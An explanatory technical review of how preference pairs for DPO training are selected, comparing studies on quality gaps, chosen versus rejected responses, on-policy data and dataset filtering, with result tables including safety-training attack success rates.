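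The two studies' findings are more consistent than their recommendations suggest. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of 200 responses are about 5.5 standard deviations apart on average. The loosest threshold in *RS-DPO* kept 5% of the 1.2 million possible pairs, those with gaps above roughly 2.8 standard deviations if the spread is the same for every prompt.

| Model | Pairs | Gap in standard deviations | AlpacaEval (%) |
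|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | $\mu + 2\sigma$ over $\mu + \sigma$ | 1 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | $\mu + 2\sigma$ over $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 4 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best over worst of 200 | about 5.5 | about 45 |
| Llama-2-7B | Threshold 0.80 | above 2.8 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Threshold 0.85 | above 3.1 | 74.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Threshold 0.90 | above 3.6 | 73.8 |

The scores can be compared only within a model, because the studies used different versions of AlpacaEval. Still, a gap of one standard deviation is clearly too narrow, gaps of around three or four work well, and wider ones may do slightly worse. A gap described as moderate in one study is wider than many of those described as large in the other.

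Xiao and colleagues derived a simpler rule from these results: reject the worst of 5 random responses and choose the best of all $n$. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but with normally distributed rewards it averages only $\mu - 1.2\sigma$. The exact position of the rejected response therefore probably matters less than avoiding the worst one. With $n = 400$, the rule brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best and worst of 400. An earlier paper had reported 48.2% with the best and worst of only 5, so the extra 395 responses added only 0.9 percentage points on this measure.

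### Ordering pairs instead of discarding them

A developer can also keep the narrow pairs and train on them later. *Curry-DPO* (2024) uses curriculum learning: it builds several pairs for each prompt from responses with quality ratings, then trains on them from easy to hard. It reports gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO, with win rates between 87% and 91% on three sets of test prompts. Standard DPO usually uses one pair per prompt, so the extra pairs may explain part of the gain.

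In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied the idea to training models to avoid harmful behaviour. Their method sorts the pairs by difficulty, draws harder ones as the model becomes more competent, and replaces the reference model during training. It matched the baseline's safety with 75% of the training data.

Replacing the reference model changes the pairs' weights as well as their order. If the current model becomes the new reference, every implicit margin returns to zero and every pair gets a weight of 0.5 again. The model can then resume learning from pairs it had stopped learning from, but the original reference model no longer limits how far it drifts.

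### The gap inside a pair of solutions

A single reward score doesn't show how the two responses in a pair differ. Lee and colleagues studied these differences in mathematical reasoning, separating the gap between two generators from the gap within each pair. They had the language model gpt-oss-120b rate every solution five times on five qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings. The table gives the average gap when s1-3B, a small reasoning model, wrote the rejected solutions and a larger model wrote the chosen ones.

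| Quality | What the judge looks for | s1-7B | s1-32B | Nemotron-49B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Use of the problem's own numbers and conditions | 1.06 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Strategy coherence | A sensible overall plan | 0.92 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Step coherence | Steps that follow from the ones before | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Computational precision | Correct arithmetic and algebra | 0.85 | 1.67 | 1.69 |
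| Signal-to-noise | Few digressions and repetitions | 0.53 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

Even the weakest pairing, with chosen solutions from s1-7B and rejected ones from s1-3B, helped Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 whose answers had been checked. Using stronger models to generate the chosen solutions barely changed Nemotron-8B's mathematics scores, but it steadily improved results on science questions and programming, which the training data didn't cover.

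Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement in other subjects to the widening gap within pairs. That is plausible, but a stronger model also puts more knowledge into the chosen solutions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The judged gap in step coherence also levels off while the models writing the chosen solutions are still improving. It was 2.01 when Nemotron-8B wrote them and 2.08 when the 49B model did, although the 49B model solves more than twice as many of the programming problems.

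The obvious difference between a good and a bad solution is whether the final answer is right. To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues had Nemotron-4B write all the solutions to 3,500 problems. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each combination of preferred and rejected answers: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1. Right over wrong raised it most, to 73.0, and wrong over wrong least, to 71.9.

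On science questions, scores depended mainly on the rejected solution. They were 57.3 and 57.1 when it was wrong, and 56.7 and 56.6 when it was right. These differences are small, but Lee and colleagues point out that they fit the evidence that DPO learns mostly by lowering the probability of rejected responses.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the answer. But correct solutions should contain better reasoning on average, so training a model to prefer wrong ones should teach worse reasoning and lower its score. In the delta learning experiments, reversing the labels did make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct slightly worse than before training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the model still improved when trained to prefer wrong solutions over right ones, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with the contrast between the solutions.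 They also kept the best-performing checkpoint near the end of each run, which could raise every combination's score slightly above the starting model's. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels would show how large this common gain is.

Their selection experiment used 16,500 pairs, each with a response from s1-32B preferred over one from s1-3B. For each quality, they kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in that quality. The best sets of 1,000 raised scores by about 2 points on easy mathematics, 2.3 on hard mathematics and 0.8 on science. On hard mathematics, training on all 16,500 pairs gave a score of 60%, and every set of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that.

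Selecting pairs by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best results. A solution scores lower on step coherence when, for example, it introduces a number without explanation or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the previous line. But this quality is hard to separate from the others. The top 1,000 pairs for step coherence and the top 1,000 for strategy coherence shared 87.1% of their members, so only about 130 pairs in each set were not in the other. The sets for factuality and signal-to-noise overlapped much less, at 28.1%.

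Lee and colleagues compared the selected sets with the full set and the untrained model, but not with 5,000 random pairs. If 5,000 random pairs did just as well, the result would show that the full set was larger than necessary, not that the judge had found the useful pairs. The judge, a 120-billion-parameter model, also has to rate all 16,500 pairs before selection. Rating both solutions in each pair five times takes 165,000 responses, so selection saves training time but may not save computation overall.

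### Cleaning up public datasets

Many developers start from preference data that others have labelled. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open datasets by training the same models on each with fixed settings. The table gives the averages over 14 benchmarks for two of the models.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
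| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

(ORPO here is a dataset named after a preference loss.) The averages combine gains on some tests with losses on others. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, more than any other dataset, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Selecting pairs only by the size of their gap wouldn't account for this, because the drop comes from which subjects the dataset covers.

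Djuhera and colleagues then scored every response with a separate reward model. It gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because coding errors are easier to recognise than small differences in helpfulness. Some of the disagreements in the other datasets are the reward model's errors rather than labelling mistakes. Under Bradley–Terry, a constant reward gap of 1.1 would produce 75% agreement, so even careful labellers would disagree this often if most of the pairs were moderately close.

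Djuhera and colleagues used these scores to build UltraMix, a new mixture drawn from all five datasets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts, useful subjects and a reward score that supported the label, and removed redundant ones. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and did better on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by reward alone wasn't enough. UltraMix changes both the balance of subjects and the quality of the labels, so its results don't separate the effects of the two.

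### When a good selector builds poor pairs

All these methods use a score that separates good responses from bad ones. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) found in an engineering task that such a score can still produce poor training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model had to propose feasible engine designs with a required mass. A critic gave each design a feasibility score $s_F$ and a mass score $s_M$, and ranked the designs by $w s_F + s_M$.

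A weight of $w = 0.005$ did best in validation for picking one design out of 16. Cieślak and Łubiński then built 4,000 preference pairs with each of several weights, and trained the same model on each set with DPO. They also tried a gate, which ranks designs by mass only if they pass a feasibility check. The last column shows how often the trained model met both requirements when a fixed evaluator picked one of its 16 designs.

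| Ranking used to build the pairs | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.005$ | 0.13 | 0.82 | 57.1 |
| $w = 0.1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 77.0 |
| $w = 1$ | 0.64 | 0.11 | 59.6 |
| Gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 75.8 |

The weight that worked best for picking designs produced the worst preference pairs in the table, because picking uses only the top of the ranking, while a pair also needs a design from lower down. With $w = 0.005$, the rejected designs had the wrong mass but were nearly as feasible as the chosen ones, so the model learned little about feasibility from these pairs. With $w = 1$, the gap was wide on feasibility but almost absent on mass.

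The problem in this counterexample doesn't arise in every task. On grade-school math, training on pairs built with the gate gave a success rate of 64.2%, and training on pairs built with a simple sum of scores gave 64.7%. In a third task, designing programs that process heart recordings within time and memory limits, weights tuned for picking did about as well as the gate because they produced mostly the same pairs.

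Cieślak and Łubiński also proposed choosing the weight in advance by balancing the gaps on the two requirements. They registered a test of this method on the heart-recording task before training, and the method failed. A Llama model reached 17.1% with the balanced pairs and 50.7% with the gate, and a Phi model reached 52.3% and 71.5%. With a third model, Gemma, the balanced pairs did better than the gate, but success was rare with either. Measuring the gap on each quality can reveal a lopsided dataset, but a developer still has to train a model to find out whether the pairs work.

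## Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

A developer can widen the quality gap by improving the chosen response, worsening the rejected one, or both. Pairing the best of many samples with the worst, for example, does both. Pan and colleagues argue that most of the benefit comes from the better chosen response. They think the rejected response has to differ enough to give the model something to learn, but that making it even worse adds little.

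Other researchers have found that the rejected response affects DPO's updates more than the chosen one does. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a response can strongly influence training even if its quality hardly matters.

### The policy that DPO converges to

Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_l$, and each pair combines independent draws from the two. Pan and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is then lowest for the policy

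$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The policy that DPO trains toward, meaning the model's distribution over responses, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a power of $\pi_w/\pi_l$, the ratio of how often the response is chosen to how often it is rejected. The proof doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO in effect maximises the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, whatever the annotators valued.

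If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. But they used 0.1 themselves, and they report that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, which gives a very different result. The table shows a hypothetical prompt with three kinds of answer.

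| Answer | Reference and rejected | Chosen | Policy at $\beta = 1$ | Policy at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 30% | 30% | 96% |
| Fair | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| Poor | 30% | 20% | 20% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's answers are good far more often than the chosen responses are. Training usually stops long before this optimum, but the formula doesn't limit the policy to the quality of the chosen responses. This is consistent with the finding that models have improved by training on pairs whose chosen responses were weaker than their own.

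The formula also treats the two distributions symmetrically, since halving a response's share of the rejected data has the same effect as doubling its share of the chosen data. Pan and colleagues argue for an asymmetry because very different rejected distributions can lead to similar policies if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. Suppose a blunder appears in 1% of chosen responses. If it appears in 30% or 60% of rejected responses, its chosen-to-rejected ratio is tiny either way, and the blunder disappears. But if it appears in only 0.1% of them, the ratio is 10, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy strongly favours the blunder over a good answer whose ratio is 3. The rejected responses have to include the model's mistakes, but including them twice as often gains little.

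*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works out the mirror image of Pan and colleagues' special case. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, only one distribution of rejected responses leads to a given target policy $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

In this case the rejected responses determine everything the model learns. At $\beta = 0.1$, if a response's frequency among the rejected responses falls by only 7% relative to another's, its odds against that other response double.

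The theory assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent, which is far from true of CLAIR pairs, where the chosen response is an edit of the rejected one. The formula uses only the overall distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If a prompt had many pairs, shuffling which draft went with which revision would not change the formula's prediction. The argument for minimal contrast depends on that pairing, so the formula neither supports nor contradicts it.

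### When DPO becomes imitation

Pan and colleagues also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model writes a new rejected response at each step. They show that this is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

The proof starts from the DPO weight, which is close to a straight line when the margin is small:

$$\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$$

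The constant ½ gives equal weight to the push up on the chosen response and the push down on the rejected one. But the rejected responses are samples from the current model, and for such samples the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so the pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average. Only the push towards the chosen responses remains, which is the SFT gradient. The other part of the weight mainly adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training therefore approximately minimises

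$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The linear approximation is accurate only when the margin is small. At a margin of 0.8, the true weight is 0.31 and the approximation gives 0.30, but at a margin of 4, the true weight is 0.02 and the approximation gives −0.5.

To test the result, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with online DPO and with SFT, using the same high-quality chosen responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Online DPO scored 37.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8, up from 12.7 before training. On four other benchmarks, the two methods were within a point of each other. Their scores were also close when the prompts came from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the rejected responses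 may have helped slightly.

Ordinary DPO gained more from its rejected responses. When Pan and colleagues paired the same chosen responses with very poor rejected ones, the model scored 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the SFT model. But it beat the SFT model by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The reduction to SFT also fails if the rejected responses come from the model but are never updated. At the first step they are samples from the current model, so their effects on training cancel out, but this stops being true as the model moves away from its old answers. In the Llama-3 experiment, for example, SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers improved the model, but DPO that paired them with Llama's own answers made it worse.

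### Changing one response at a time

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other, averaging each result over three training runs. The table shows the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, with average reward scores in brackets. Scores closer to zero are better.

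| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low (−4.9) | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium (−4.2) | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High (−3.2) | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
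| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the chosen response matters more. With the best response as chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whatever the rejected response was. With the worst response as rejected, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen response improved. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, which could explain the rise. But when the gaps were similar, the pair with the better chosen response still did better. Choosing the best response over the low one (a gap of 4.0) scored 8.7 points higher than choosing the low one over the worst (a gap of 3.6).

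The other benchmarks support the claim less well. Varying either response changed GSM8K scores by 1.8 points. On IFEval, varying the rejected response changed scores by 1.4 points and varying the chosen one changed them by 1.6. High-over-worst pairs beat best-over-high pairs on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2, so on those benchmarks a worse rejected response made up for a worse chosen one. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected response changes, but in the UltraFeedback results, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all fall steadily as it improves.

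When models were trained on pairs built from the 4,603 Open Assistant 2 prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 15.2 to 20.9 as the chosen response improved, but stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when the rejected response changed. Training on any version of this dataset lowered IFEval scores. The largest drop, from 74.3 to 66.5, came from pairs with a low-quality chosen response and the worst response as the rejected one.

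The best tier may differ from the others in style as well as quality, because Pan and colleagues added responses from Mistral models to have enough to choose from. To defend using a reward model, they compared it with an AI judge on 10,000 prompts where the two disagreed. DPO did better on the pairs selected by the reward model.

### The swap test

Pan and colleagues built another set of UltraFeedback pairs to separate the quality of the chosen response from the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected. They made four datasets, one for each combination of high or low chosen quality and large or small gap, and two more by swapping in rejected responses from a different dataset.

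| Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

One comparison by Pan and colleagues overstates the effect of the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. They attribute gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points to a wider gap and describe chosen quality as constant, but the chosen scores differ, at −2.98 against −3.56 for the 4.6-point gain and −5.15 against −6.59 for the 3.0-point gain.

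The swaps avoid this problem because the chosen responses are identical. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added only 0.8. The effects on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K were under a point.

Some datasets in the same table share their rejected responses, which allows two clean tests of the chosen response. With the rejected score at −4.90, improving the chosen score from −3.56 to −2.98 added 3.2 points. With the rejected score at −8.08, improving the chosen score from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.9 points. Therefore, 3.2 of the 4.6 points that Pan and colleagues attributed to a wider gap came from slightly better chosen responses.

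This is the best evidence for the paper's claim, and correcting the flawed comparison makes it stronger. The evidence covers only gaps of at least 1.3 on this reward model's scale. The paper's formula implies that the signal disappears when the chosen and rejected distributions are the same, so the rejected response must matter more at some gap below 1.3.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Kim and colleagues, including two of Pan's co-authors, reports a smaller effect from improving only the chosen responses. Tülu-3-8B-SFT generated 16 new responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best one replaced the chosen response if it scored higher. The model trained on the new pairs beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, and in 58.6% after a second round. The same reward model judged the comparisons, which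 may have inflated these modest gains.

### Responses that are not in the data

Pan and colleagues give another reason to include good responses in the data. They prove that if a response never appears in the preference pairs, a DPO step leaves its likelihood unchanged. They conclude that DPO can't promote good behaviour that the pairs don't contain.

The proof treats each response's likelihood as a separate number that training can adjust without affecting the others. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so adjusting one likelihood can affect the others. If the theorem held for real models, training on the UltraFeedback prompts couldn't change a model's answers to any other prompt, but Pan and colleagues' model nearly tripled its score on AlpacaEval 2.

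Kim and colleagues prove the same theorem, then show where it fails. They took one DPO step on a single pair and measured how the likelihoods of other responses changed. The likelihood of an unrelated response barely changed, as the theorem predicts, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this drop to interference between related responses.

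Good responses therefore don't have to appear in the data word for word, but the pairs should probably contain something related to each behaviour a developer wants.

### The pull of the rejected response

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho and colleagues argue that DPO can reach a low loss just by suppressing the rejected response. In their example, the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising the chosen response's probability to the maximum of 1 adds only 0.09 to the margin. Lowering the rejected response's probability to one in a billion adds 1.84, and lowering it further would keep increasing the margin.

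This imbalance is greatest for short responses. A long response that starts with a log-likelihood of −200 could in principle add 20 to the margin before its probability reaches 1.

*SGDPO* (2025) describes how the imbalance grows during training. If $X_w$ and $X_l$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses divided by their starting values, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial X_w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial X_l}\right| = \frac{X_l}{X_w}$$

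Once the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, the loss is four times as sensitive to $X_l$ as to $X_w$. *InfoPO* (2025) similarly argues that the gradient for the rejected response becomes extremely large as that response's probability approaches zero, and that this lowers the chosen response's probability when the two share tokens.

These derivatives exaggerate the effect because they measure sensitivity to a response's probability, while training changes the model's parameters. DPO gives equal weight to the parameter gradients of the two log-likelihoods. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to its own score is $1 - p$, which is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. An unlikely response does tend to produce a larger gradient, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that rejected responses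 often have larger gradients, but the gradient with respect to each token's score never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token is.

Cho and colleagues observed the suppression when they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of an UltraFeedback dataset. With DPO, both responses became less likely, and the probability of the rejected one fell faster. Responses outside the data must therefore have gained probability. The setting was extreme, with 100 passes over the data and a learning rate 100 times the peak rate in Pan and colleagues' DPO runs.

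Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$, and any further reduction in the loss has to come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

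| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO did best in every column, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a lead of 1.6 to 1.9 points over DPO could be chance.

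If the gains are real, they support Pan and colleagues' practical advice. Cho and colleagues show that much of the optimization in plain DPO acts on the rejected response, and their results suggest that a model learns more when the loss limits this. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they didn't vary the quality of the rejected responses.

### When the rejected response decides the result

Pan and colleagues' claim holds best when the chosen responses are worth imitating. SFT on their best responses produced almost the whole AlpacaEval 2 gain, so the rejected responses could add little on that benchmark. But in the delta learning experiments, SFT on the chosen responses made the models worse, so the gains from DPO must have depended on the contrast with the rejected ones.

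The rejected response can also matter a lot when the model writes both responses. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, widening the gap between the two responses by changing only the rejected one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 13.6 points, compared with at most 1.4 in the swap test. This is probably because a model has less to learn from imitating its own good answers than from imitating a better model's, so more of the gain comes from the contrast between the responses.

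Strong chosen responses can also fail to help if the rejected ones are nearly as strong. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models answer each prompt, then used a reward model that also estimated how uncertain each score was to pick two answers for a judge to compare. One established method, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible sets of rewards and takes the top answer from each, so both answers tend to be good. The paper's new method takes the top answer from one set and the bottom answer from the other. Across four datasets, models trained on the new method's pairs did better on average than those trained on pairs from established methods like double Thompson sampling.

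*Instruction Quality Matters* recommends the opposite. It argues that clearer prompts improve the worst samples, and that the narrower gap between chosen and rejected responses keeps the DPO weight from shrinking to zero. But in Pan and colleagues' results, better rejected responses never clearly helped when the chosen response was the best one. Any gain from clearer prompts could instead come from the chosen responses, which also improve.

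Pan and colleagues' last experiment suggests that the source of the rejected response may matter more than its quality. They made some of the UltraFeedback pairs partly on-policy. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they generated eight new answers with Tülu-3-8B-SFT and kept the one the reward model scored highest. If this answer scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the chosen response and the original chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the original rejected response.

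| Original pairs | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Low quality | 0% | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy responses help mainly when the chosen responses are already good. The gain for low-quality pairs may be even smaller than the 1.9 points that 10% on-policy pairs appear to add. The listed chosen score of −4.18 belongs to the medium tier, but the baseline of 25.8 is the result for low over worst. Compared with the medium-over-worst result of 26.7, the gain is 1.0 point.

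In the high-quality pairs, the original chosen response was the best of five, so the model's own new answer probably became the rejected response in most cases. If so, replacing a tenth of the rejected responses with the model's own answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points, more than the 2.9-point difference between the best and worst choices of tier for the rejected response.

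## Whose responses to use

Pan and colleagues raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by using answers from the model being trained in a tenth of the pairs. In the Llama-3 experiment, DPO's best gain was also larger with judged pairs of Llama's own answers than with judged pairs from other models. But Tülu improved as much with pairs written by two small Qwen models as with its developers' original data, so the model's own answers aren't essential.

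The argument for using the model's own responses is that they contain the mistakes it makes. If a model tends to write programs that fail on empty lists, its rejected programs will include this error, and DPO will make the error less likely. Another model's mistakes may be ones it would never make, and training against those changes nothing that a user would notice.

A rejected response written by the model being trained is likely under the reference model and usually resembles the model's good answers, so lowering its likelihood can make those answers less likely too. If the chosen response comes from a different model, the two responses also differ in style, and training may teach the model to distinguish their sources. Taking both responses from the model being trained removes most of the difference in style, but then the chosen response contains nothing the model couldn't already write.

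### Mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared off-policy and on-policy responses using the same training method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The off-policy pairs used two responses already in the dataset. For the on-policy pairs, the model in training answered each prompt several times. In both cases, a reward model chose the better and worse responses.

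Llama scored 5.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2's mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on its coding prompts when trained on on-policy pairs rather than off-policy pairs. Off-policy pairs led to better results on creative writing, by 2.9 points, and personal recommendations, by 3.3 points. Response length didn't explain these differences. Li and Khashabi conclude that a model's own answers help most on tasks with a right answer, while other models' answers help on tasks where people may like quite different responses.

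Each category covers only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. On 100 prompts, a win rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the differences on the open-ended tasks could be due to chance. Even the mathematics scores measure GPT-4 Turbo's preferences rather than correctness.

The proposed method, SimpleMix, takes half the pairs from each source and keeps the total number the same. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, including results with a second dataset, HelpSteer2.

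| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |
| Tülu, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |

The mixture did best every time. Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points over training on one source, but that figure matches only the Tülu results. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.0 points.

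The mixture's gain may come from better responses, since variety alone doesn't seem to explain it. When Llama sampled more randomly, or followed a prompt asking for different answers, scores fell to between 21.4% and 26.9%. The reward model also rated the mixture's responses far higher than Llama's in any of these settings, at −3.4 compared with −9.4 or lower.

In another experiment, they kept between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, choosing those with the highest total reward, the highest likelihood under the starting model, the widest reward gap or the least similar responses. Choosing by total reward worked best at every size except 50%, so having two good responses mattered more than a wide gap. This fits Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the quality of the chosen response.

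The best source may also depend on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found on-policy data three times as effective as existing data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It proposes that alignment has an early stage, in which a model needs diverse data, and a later stage, in which it needs high-quality data. If so, a developer who can't tell which stage a model has reached could reasonably mix on-policy and existing data.

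### Safety training with several models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that the source of the responses had a much larger effect when they trained models to resist harmful requests. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same SFT on general and safety data. They then built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained every model on each of the seven sets with DPO.

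They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of such requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The table averages the success rates over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Success by GPT-4o's rating (%) | Success by missing refusal phrase (%) |
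|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | Model's own | 57 | 86 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54 | 77 |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 55 | 85 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28 | 63 |
| Best from those six and five stronger models | Worst from the same eleven | 22 | 36 |
| Original pair, labelled by people | Original pair, labelled by people | 26 | 74 |
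| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14 | 54 |

On five general benchmarks, the same recipes produced almost identical averages, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

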